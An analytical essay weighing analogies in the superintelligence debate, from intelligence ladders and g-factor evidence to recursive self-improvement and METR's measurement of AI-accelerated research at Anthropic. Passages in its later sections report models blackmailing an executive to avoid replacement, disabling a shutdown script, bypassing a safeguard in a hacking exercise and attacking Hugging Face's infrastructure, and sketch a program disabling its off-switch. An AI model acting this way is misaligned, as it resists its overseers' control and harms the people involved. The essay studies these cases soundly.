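Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both sides estimate what one would do by comparing it with things they know. Believers point to the gap between people and ants, and ask the reader to imagine being the ant. Critics point to a cat that won't get into its carrier or a genius who won't get off the sofa, to argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee power over others or the motivation to act. When Cegłowski wrote in October 2016 and Graves replied the following January, they had little else to base their arguments on. Pinker and Alexander still use such comparisons, although there are now also AI systems to measure.

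### The ladder from mouse to machine

The most common comparison puts all minds on one ladder, with mice near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then a dull person, then Einstein, and many empty rungs above him. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* explains why this picture is alarming. If the whole human range covers only a couple of rungs, a machine still below the dull person might pass Einstein before anyone noticed.

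People who work with computers readily think of intelligence as a ladder. They are used to measuring processors by clock speed and ranking AI models on leaderboards, and a number that has risen for years can presumably rise again. In an email exchange with Pinker, the commentator Richard Hanania also suggested that IQ tests have attracted so many bad objections that the arguments about them may have primed people to see intelligence as a real quantity, on a single scale that covers other species and machines.

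Cegłowski complained in his talk on Idle Words that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence like processor speed. A fast computer can simulate a slower one of any design, and believers assume that a clever enough machine could likewise model its human creators, however differently it was built. He added that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing at people, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity a machine could maximise. He suggested that human intelligence might be a compromise, and that a much cleverer being might be too full of despair to act.

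Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the ladder analogy at greater length in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns beats any human on one of them. An AI would be ahead of people on some dimensions and behind on others, so in his view "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.

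Believers reply with a parody, quoted in AGI Friday. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. A lorry is an obvious counterexample. The parody shows that things with many dimensions can sometimes be compared. But a lorry is larger than a person on every measure of size that anyone cares about, and the dispute is over whether AI will surpass human thinking in the same way.

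Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker did not dispute the score that psychologists extract from IQ tests, but he compared it to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. He preferred to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a tactic that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

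Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence either, but he gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen were added, and they could all talk to one another, they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Anyone who thinks the brain is a kind of computer has to grant that such a machine is possible in principle, and whether people can build one is then an engineering question.

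Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend beyond his own field, and that he had once declared world government the only escape from self-destruction. He also argued that extra speed helps little in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number of candidates, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle theories with only ten more elements. Aaronson rightly called this a switcheroo, because the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's knack for skipping hopeless candidates as well as the extra speed.

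Pinker's remaining objection is stronger. Scientists learn from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, and thinking faster doesn't speed these up. This limit matters much less in subjects that need no experiments. In 2022 Aaronson named original mathematical proofs as one thing to watch for by the end of the decade, and by October 2026 Alexander could cite an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

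Pinker returned to the theme in his open letter of September 2026. In the passage that Alexander quotes, he accuses doomers of extrapolating one quantity from animals to dull humans to smart humans and on to an omniscient machine. He says that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

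Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just short of the human level. If the trend continues, this is a good answer to the charge that the word "intelligence" is meaningless. It doesn't answer the objection that experiments take time, since a machine could be cleverer than everyone alive and still need ten years to run a ten-year trial.

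### Whether abilities rise together

Alexander also defends the ladder itself, arguing that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, the general factor. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. Alexander says that researchers have found the same structure in rats and primates and something similar in birds, that whole species can also be ranked on a general factor, and that the pattern appears in AI too.

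There is decent evidence for a general cognitive ability within single species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice that learned one of five tasks well tended to do well on the others, with one factor accounting for 38–43% of the differences in performance. Researchers have found a similar pattern in most of the bird species they have tested, but not in song sparrows. Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, drew on a wider set of studies and found a weaker relationship. The 555 correlations between animals' abilities averaged 0.185, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. At that level, an animal's score on one task explains about 3% of the variation in its score on another.

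Comparisons between species are even less reliable. For birds, Alexander cites a study by MacLean and colleagues, who tested 567 animals from 36 species. This was a narrow test of intelligence. *The comparative science of “self-control”* explains that there were only two tasks, both concerning self-control. In one, the animal had to stop searching for food in its usual place after watching someone move it elsewhere. In the other, it had to reach round a transparent cylinder instead of bumping into it. Species with bigger brains did better overall, but *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that the link was significant only among monkeys and apes.

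Crows and their relatives also don't fit the ranking neatly. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match the apes despite having far smaller brains. Alexander suspects that the number of neurons matters more than brain size, which could explain the result because birds' neurons are tightly packed. Toddlers are harder to fit into the ranking. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an earlier experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and far better on social ones.

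Alexander's best support comes from Simon Reader and Kevin Laland. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes how they collected reports of primates inventing things, using tools and learning from one another, and found that the three were correlated across species. Alexander is right that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, but his claim that all the studies confirm a general factor across animals is too strong. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, still calls the link between brain size and cognitive ability "highly controversial".

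The correlations are far higher among AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. Zhu's own figure is 0.79, using a different set of twelve benchmarks and 96 recent models and settings with scores on all of them. The research group Epoch AI found a median of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

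Much of this correlation comes from the models' release dates. If a car came out in ten yearly editions, each with better brakes and a better radio than the last, brake quality and radio quality would correlate almost perfectly, even though improving the radio does nothing for the brakes. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the models' general score. Removing the effect of date reduced the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was small enough that this drop could be due to chance, and a large general factor remained in any case.

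Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability drives them all, so a developer who raises it gets better performance everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. The second-largest pattern in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at carrying out jobs with software tools and rather poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what the company had chosen to work on. Krakauer's results also favour the contingent world. Across four tests, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% after companies began building models specialised for reasoning, but the first figure is based on eight models and the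 second on four.

Alexander favours something like the deep world because, he says, newer models improve at sonnets and political forecasting, often without specific training in either. Who is right may not matter for whether AI will overtake people, since Epoch notes that companies can keep improving everything at once for as long as their money, data and computing power last. It matters more for how suddenly that might happen. In the contingent world, a company that builds a superb programmer would still have to pay to build a superb strategist and a superb persuader.

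None of these correlations shows where humans belong on the scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and models on a single scale, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable" because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for models.

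The rungs of the ladder aren't evenly spaced either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, and that the step from IQ 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The claim that all of humanity fits into a narrow band therefore lacks a unit for measuring the band's width. Believers can still say that machines will surpass people, but they can't use the ladder to predict how quickly a machine would cross the human range.

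### Where the machines still stumble

The best recent evidence for Pinker's view comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note that AI has recently reached gold-medal standard in a world programming final and contributed to formally verified mathematics. They then test it on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each original question had to be simple to explain, easy for someone without special knowledge, and basic enough that a leading model's failure would be embarrassing.

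On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, will all be right only 89% of the time. But an employer who wants to leave a machine unsupervised cares about the lower figure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

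The ladder analogy doesn't easily fit a machine that does research mathematics and miscounts mugs. But the researchers designed the test to find weak spots, keeping a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary tasks, and 96% is high for questions chosen this way.

AI models' weak spots also disappear. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, once had the heading "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". Nine people had averaged 83.7% on it, just ahead of Claude Fable's 81.9%. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out the words "Still Surpasses".

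People's abilities are uneven too. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgement, including questions about scenes in which something had moved. People answered 84% of these correctly when the movement didn't affect the answer but only 68.5% when it did, because they tended to answer as if nothing had moved. GPT-6 Astra scored above the human average in every category on real images, but people outscored all the standard models on simulated ones. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

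The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the AGI Friday essay, expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them, however skilled they become. They may learn to work around these weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. He thinks the danger of extinction remains, but he expects it to look much weirder than a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

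### Cats, emus and hired help

A machine could be far more intelligent than people without having any power over them. Programmers may overlook this, because in chess or in code the cleverer solution normally wins. Cegłowski illustrates the point with animals. Stephen Hawking, he says, could have devoted his career to the psychology of cats and still not talked an unwilling one into a carrier. He denies that the example mocks Hawking's disability, since an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to get what it wanted by talking. Einstein could have used his arms to force the cat in, but a cat can put up a good fight. Cegłowski's last example is from the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull the emus that were ruining farmers' crops, and the birds scattered and survived.

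Graves replied for MIRI that an internet connection is enough. A program can trade shares, send emails, rent computing power, copy itself and hire freelancers, so it could pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats. They understand language, act on abstract ideas and want money, so a program could persuade, employ or blackmail them through text alone.

Graves said of the emus that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes breed far faster than people, but geneticists have designed males that have only sons, who do the same, until too few females remain to sustain the population.

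Cegłowski's cat analogies consider only the genius and the cat. Hawking worked with assistants, any of whom could have fetched a towel and gloves to handle the cat. Humans also mostly control the larger facts of a cat's life, including whether it has kittens. In the emu analogy, the birds faced a small, half-hearted expedition, and the government later got better results by paying hunters a bounty. The emus could also survive without defeating Australia, as long as fighting them was more trouble than it was worth. That might be reassuring if a superintelligence had little to gain from fighting people, but not if it wanted their land.

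Graves's rat analogy leaves out just as much. Rats didn't build humans, can't read their plans and can't switch them off. People have each of these advantages over AI to some degree, although nobody knows how long that will last. It also took people thousands of years to get from clubs to birth control as ways of controlling rats, and rats are still plentiful. Some of that time was spent finding things out, which is Pinker's point about experiments. Hanania adds that intelligence may have diminishing returns, so that beyond some point more of it achieves very little. The cat is an extreme example because the obstacle is physical and can't be removed by thinking.

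AGI Friday compares humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees, which may be better than people at a few specific tasks but survive because people allow it. The comparison is right that a few remaining strengths would do little to help the weaker side. But it compares chimpanzees with all of human civilisation, which no single brain could have built, however large.

The attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure has settled one part of this dispute. The models that carried it out had no bodies, so a program doesn't need a body to do more than talk. Breaking into one company's computers is still very far from overpowering everyone, and both sides still argue about that step mainly through analogies with animals.

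### What a clever machine would want

A powerful machine might also have no interest in using its power. The smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski suggests that an AI might use its superhuman powers of persuasion only to make people bring it brownies.

Cegłowski uses the roommate analogy to argue against the assumption that any intelligent machine will want to improve itself and conquer the galaxy. He argues separately against the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Its standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that runs a paperclip factory and ends up turning everything into paper clips, including people. Cegłowski doesn't believe that a mind able to discuss Shakespeare could have so simple a purpose. He says that complex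 minds probably have complex motives, and that the machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips.

His two arguments are in tension, because the roommate combined great intelligence with trivial goals, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Graves adds that a complex system can serve a simple goal, as a corporation does when thousands of people plan and negotiate to raise a single measure of its value. If a machine ranks its plans by the expected number of paper clips, it will choose to build a factory rather than write a poem, whatever a human says in favour of poetry.

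Pinker thinks the paperclip scenario is preposterous, and said so again in his open letter to Alexander. But in the 2022 essay he wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and that someone has to build it into a system from outside. That is very close to the orthogonality thesis and puts him on Bostrom's side against Cegłowski, though he and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions from it. Pinker argues that people care about power and status because natural selection gave them those goals, along with comfort, curiosity and love for their families. Nobody selected AI for those goals, so he thinks that expecting "an alpha-male lust for domination" from a tool confuses a trait of primates with a trait of intelligence.

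This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but Bostrom and Graves don't assume a machine would enjoy ruling people. They argue that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a program processes 1,000 invoices a day and earns one point for each, and its owner plans to switch it off after ten days. If it does nothing to prevent this, it will earn 10,000 points. If it spends the first day disabling the switch and then works until day 100, it will earn 99,000. A program that only maximizes points will choose the second plan, without malice, fear or any wish to dominate.

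By the same calculation, a program that earns points only for the invoices that arrived this morning would lose time and gain nothing by disabling the switch. The argument also fails if the program can't look that far ahead, would probably get caught, or loses points for disobedience. So the orthogonality thesis shows only that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible, and the usefulness of survival explains why some goals would make a machine dangerous. Neither point establishes how likely a company is to build such a machine.

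Graves thought in 2017 that an AI was fairly likely to be a maximiser, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Textbook models of a rational agent all maximise something, and companies will pay for systems that get more done, while nobody needs a perfect World of Warcraft player. He conceded that people like the roommate aren't maximisers, and took this as a hint that researchers might work out how to design machines with limited ambitions.

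But nobody writes a goal into a modern language model the way Graves and Pinker both seem to imagine. Dotterrer's *In Defense of Superintelligence* discusses an interview where Yudkowsky compares developers to people who make a planter for the AI to grow in. Developers choose the data and the training process, and find out afterwards how the model behaves. So Pinker can't simply assume that the model has the goals its makers intended, and Graves can't assume that it maximises anything.

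Newport, whom Dotterrer is answering, thinks it is a mistake to say that AI systems have goals. He says that a language model guesses the next word, that an "agent" is an ordinary program that calls the model many times, and that neither has intentions. Yudkowsky prefers to ask how a system steers the world. A chess program may want nothing, but it reliably steers the board towards positions in which it wins, and its opponent has to counter that.

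Newport and Dotterrer have both discussed a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to complete a hacking exercise and reached its objective by a route its makers hadn't expected. Newport describes this as a program repeating familiar troubleshooting steps. Dotterrer replies that OpenAI had no doubt tried to prevent this sort of shortcut, and failed. Dotterrer has the stronger argument about control, because a safeguard has failed whether or not the system intended to bypass it. Newport's description still matters for prediction, because a system that stumbles on a shortcut is less of a threat than one that would try other routes to the same aim after its makers blocked the first.

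Researchers tested for that kind of persistence more directly in 2025. Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. Emails in the account showed that the firm was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Some OpenAI models disabled the script. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when they stated plainly in the instructions that the shutdown took priority.

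These tests count against the comforting version of the roommate analogy, since models did act to keep running when a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing a task. But the tests give little support to the idea that models have an ambition that persists from one task to the next. A result that changes with a sentence of instructions looks more like confusion about priorities than a desire to survive, and the experimenters designed the blackmail scenario so that the models had few other ways to avoid replacement.

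### What makes an analogy worth trusting

An analogy supports a prediction if the writer identifies a mechanism that both things share and states where the likeness ends. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein meets both conditions. The shared mechanism is Einstein's own way of thinking, and Aaronson acknowledges that the simulation would face an excruciating wait for the results of experiments. The roommate is a poor basis for a forecast, because his idleness presumably had to do with comfort, boredom and cannabis, and a server has no obvious counterpart to any of them. But a single example like him is enough to show that great intelligence needn't bring ambition.

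Yudkowsky's ant analogy holds in part. People who build houses destroy anthills without hating ants, because they are indifferent to them and have the power to clear the site. A machine could have the same indifference and power toward people. But people train the machine, read its plans and test it before it starts work, which ants can't do with a builder. The analogy therefore fits only if this training and testing fails to make the machine care about people, and it gives no reason to think that will happen.

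Aaronson also compared AI with the start of the COVID pandemic. In February 2020, sensible people looked for the flaw in a forecast of exponential growth because its conclusion seemed absurd, and by March they were asking why nobody had prepared. Pinker called the analogy unhelpful. A virus spreads by a known mechanism, in which each infected person infects others, and epidemiologists can count the cases. The analogy holds for AI only if each improvement helps produce the next, by enough to sustain the growth.

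## The argument that AI will improve itself and change the world fast

Good imagined a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one, which would design a cleverer one still. He didn't say how large each improvement would be, and that determines whether recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion or levels off. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it. If the first design takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so the whole infinite series fits into two years. Suppose instead that each gain is half the previous one. If the first is 10 points, the next is 5 and the one after that 2.5, so no machine ever gets more than 20 points ahead of the original.

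### Programs that work on themselves

Programmers have good reasons to find the loop natural. They learn early about recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller piece of the same problem. To sort a thousand names, a program can split the list in two, sort each half by the same method and merge the results. Programmers also depend on compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Many teams write their compiler in the language it translates, so that they can use the current version to build the next. To someone who works this way, an AI that writes the code for a better AI seems familiar.

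In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against the idea that AI will keep improving itself. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs. The old compiler has to translate it, so the first copy runs slowly, although the programs it produces run fast. The programmer can then use that copy to translate the new compiler's source code again, which produces a fast copy, but repeating the process brings no further gain. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this fact to test it. They build it three times in a row and treat a difference between the second and third copies as a sign of an error.

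The programmer supplied all the ideas that made the compiler faster, so it stops improving once it has applied them to itself. Good's machine would also have to do the programmer's part and come up with a new idea each time. Chiang's example shows that a program can rebuild itself forever without getting any better, though it doesn't rule out a machine that could come up with those ideas.

### The exponent that decides the speed

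A simple growth equation makes the disagreement more precise:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I stands for the ability of AI, dI/dt for the speed at which it improves, and c for help from elsewhere, such as money and chips. The exponent r measures how strongly a gain in ability speeds up further gains. If AI becomes four times as capable, it improves twice as fast when r is 0.5, four times as fast when r is 1, and eight times as fast when r is 1.5. Starting from I = 1 with c = 1, the equation gives these times:

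| r | Time until I reaches 100 | Time until I reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

When r is 0.5, AI keeps improving forever, but each hundredfold gain takes ten times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every hundredfold gain takes the same 4.6 units. When r is 1.5, each takes a tenth as long as the last, and I becomes infinite after 2 units. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth must run into some limit, but the equation doesn't show where. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, many years of progress happen in months once AI automates the research.

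Two opposing effects determine r. More capable AI does more research, but researchers take the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Suppose research output rises as I^a, and the work needed for a further 1% gain rises as I^b. The equation becomes:

dI/dt = c × I × I^a / I^b

So r = 1 + a − b, and growth explodes if a is larger than b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, r is 1.2, and I grows from 1 to a million in under 5 units of time. If b is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8, and the same growth takes 74 units. Two people who agree that AI will help to build AI can therefore predict very different futures because they differ modestly about how fast good ideas run out.

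### Brain surgery and a desert island

Cegłowski doubted that an AI would have a part it could work on to make itself smarter. In his talk on Idle Words, he pointed out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat this until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he suspected that AI would be as well. A sudden takeoff requires a feature that the program can keep improving and that makes it better at improving itself. He saw no such feature in the AI of 2016, which owed its successes to enormous amounts of data and fairly simple neural networks. Nobody could make a trained network cleverer by adjusting it directly, and the only way to improve it was to train it again on more data.

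Graves replied for MIRI that people and programs obviously differ here. A person who invents a better neuron can't install it in their own head, but a program that finds a more efficient way to do the multiplications in a neural network can patch itself, restart and run faster, or build a "child" that already has the improvement. Engineers already used computer chips to design better chips, and he thought that loop was far more impressive than anything people had achieved by trying to make better people.

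Cegłowski was right that nobody has found a single setting in a neural network that controls its intelligence. But people improve these networks without one, by writing better training code, choosing better data and running experiments. An AI that does the same work can build a better successor, which can then do the same, and neither has to modify its own network. Each must wait for the next model to finish training, though, so it's hard to believe that an AI could improve as much in a weekend as the joke-telling robot does.

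Cegłowski also argued that intelligent creatures need a long childhood, and that cleverer animals tend to need a longer one. Because an AI would have only people to learn from, he argued, they might have to look after it for decades. Graves replied that an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has handled 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A program trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. This reply works wherever records exist, but it works less well for skills such as running a six-month research project, because each attempt takes that long and few people write down every decision they make.

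His best argument uses the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, who couldn't build a boat even with a brilliant professor among them. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. They would lack the mines, factories, suppliers and colleagues that make their intelligence useful.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, developed this idea most fully in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He argued that most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a clever person born into an empty world would achieve almost nothing. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own. Civilisation solves problems that no individual could, but it gets better at this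 slowly, through billions of people over many generations. Chiang agrees that recursive self-improvement happens at the scale of a civilisation. People invented writing, better numerals and calculus, and each invention made later people better at inventing.

Chollet also argued from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised for some set of tasks. Yudkowsky replied within days that the theorem counts problems with no pattern at all, while the real universe is full of patterns. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah, and the same brains got people to the Moon. He also thought Chollet gave culture too much credit, because a chimpanzee raised among people and their books doesn't learn physics. He argued that civilisation's slow progress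 is little guide to a loop that improves brains too, because civilisation has improved nearly everything except the brains that run it.

Graves thought the island argument led to the wrong conclusion. In Graves's view, a server farm would hold "an Einstein per blade", a blade being a thin computer that slots into a rack, rather than one colossal Einstein. When one of them learned something, it could pass the skill to all the others, and anyone with spare hardware could copy a new colleague in minutes. That answers the complaint that a lone genius can't do much, and it fits how AI companies now use their models, in large teams of agents. But the castaways' real problem was that they had no factory. AI companies are better placed, since they already have chips, electricity and almost everything that people have written down. The practical question is how far better software alone could take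 them before they needed new factories, which would take time to build however much thinking went into them.

### Whether the good ideas run out

Chollet's second argument bears directly on r. Science already works like Good's loop, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but as far as he could tell, the pace of important results has stayed roughly constant. Physics did not advance noticeably more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, though far more people were working on it.

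In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict such fast, sustained growth need to provide strong evidence, and that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers haven't done so. He cites, among other reasons for doubt, work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips. The number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, and people often cite this as proof that technological progress drives further progress. Bloom's team found that sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

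The figure is less damaging in the growth equation than it sounds. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, and 18 is roughly a million to the power of 0.2. If AI research got harder at the same rate, b would be about 0.2, and the loop would still explode as long as a was higher than that. The chip industry had to hire more researchers because better chips didn't make each one a million times more productive. If AI systems did the research, they might become more productive as they improved, as believers argue. But nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at the same rate as chip-making, and Thorstad has other objections that don't depend on Bloom's figure.

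One objection is that bottlenecks limit progress. The part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go, a principle engineers know as Amdahl's law. If checking takes 10% of a project's time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project goes only ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that the engineers who review it have become the new bottleneck. Such a bottleneck may be temporary, since a company can try to automate the reviewing too. But it would then have to trust AI to check AI, which people worried about control would rather it didn't do.

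In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky had tried to answer the worry about diminishing returns. Evolution roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains within a few million years, and the later increases seem to have added at least as much ability as the earlier ones. He took this as a sign that cognitive improvements don't become steeply harder to make. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks r must be tiny. But AI developers have to buy chips and run experiments, which evolution didn't, and nobody has a unit for comparing the step from ape to early human with the step from early human to us.

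### What METR found at Anthropic

In September 2026 Newport called the self-improvement loop "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction solemnly without dealing with the technical details. He says Silicon Valley futurists have told the same story since the 1960s. His criticism fits much of the older debate, in which neither side had anything to measure, but by November 2026 there was something to measure.

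A small team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. The team studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

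The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other developers tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

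Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Someone who looks only at released models can explain them by a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise ordinary progress, but that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck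 that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

AI is speeding up AI research, so Newport's "crutch" no longer describes the whole argument. But a doubled pace doesn't establish the value of r. A better tool could have doubled Anthropic's speed just once, as a dishwasher saves the same half-hour every evening without leading to a better dishwasher. In the equation, that would be a rise in c. One change of pace within two and a half years can't show that r is above 1. Someone would have to find that the percentage growth in ability keeps rising as the models improve, and that AI's help is the cause.

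The index also lacks a natural unit, which is another form of the ladder problem from the debate about intelligence. If each point stands for the same percentage gain in ability, steady progress already corresponds to r = 1, and progress that speeds up because of AI suggests a higher r. If each point stands for the same fixed amount of ability, progress speeds up with any r above 0, including values that never lead to an explosion. METR itself says that the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

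Part of Newport's technical complaint also still holds. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". So far, AI has greatly sped up work that people know how to specify. If superintelligence needs several ideas that nobody has had yet, as Newport believes, the measurement doesn't show that AI can supply them.

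### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher, and the steps show what else limits the loop.

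Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better algorithms. If each supplies half of normal progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

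Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and on the computing power they need to test ideas. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling output therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain it. Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers now get the benefit of about ten times their own labour, close to the twelvefold gain its staff informally report. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside.

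Both sides can use these figures. Ten times the labour for twice the progress is a steep case of diminishing returns, much as Thorstad would expect. If the same relation held further up, a hundred times the labour would make progress about four times as fast, and a thousand times the labour about eight. No company could hire a thousand times as many researchers, but it may well be able to run a thousand times as many copies of a model, or of a better one. The speed of progress then depends on whether AI labour grows faster than the work gets harder. In these calculations, Cotra assumes an answer for the present but gives none for the future.

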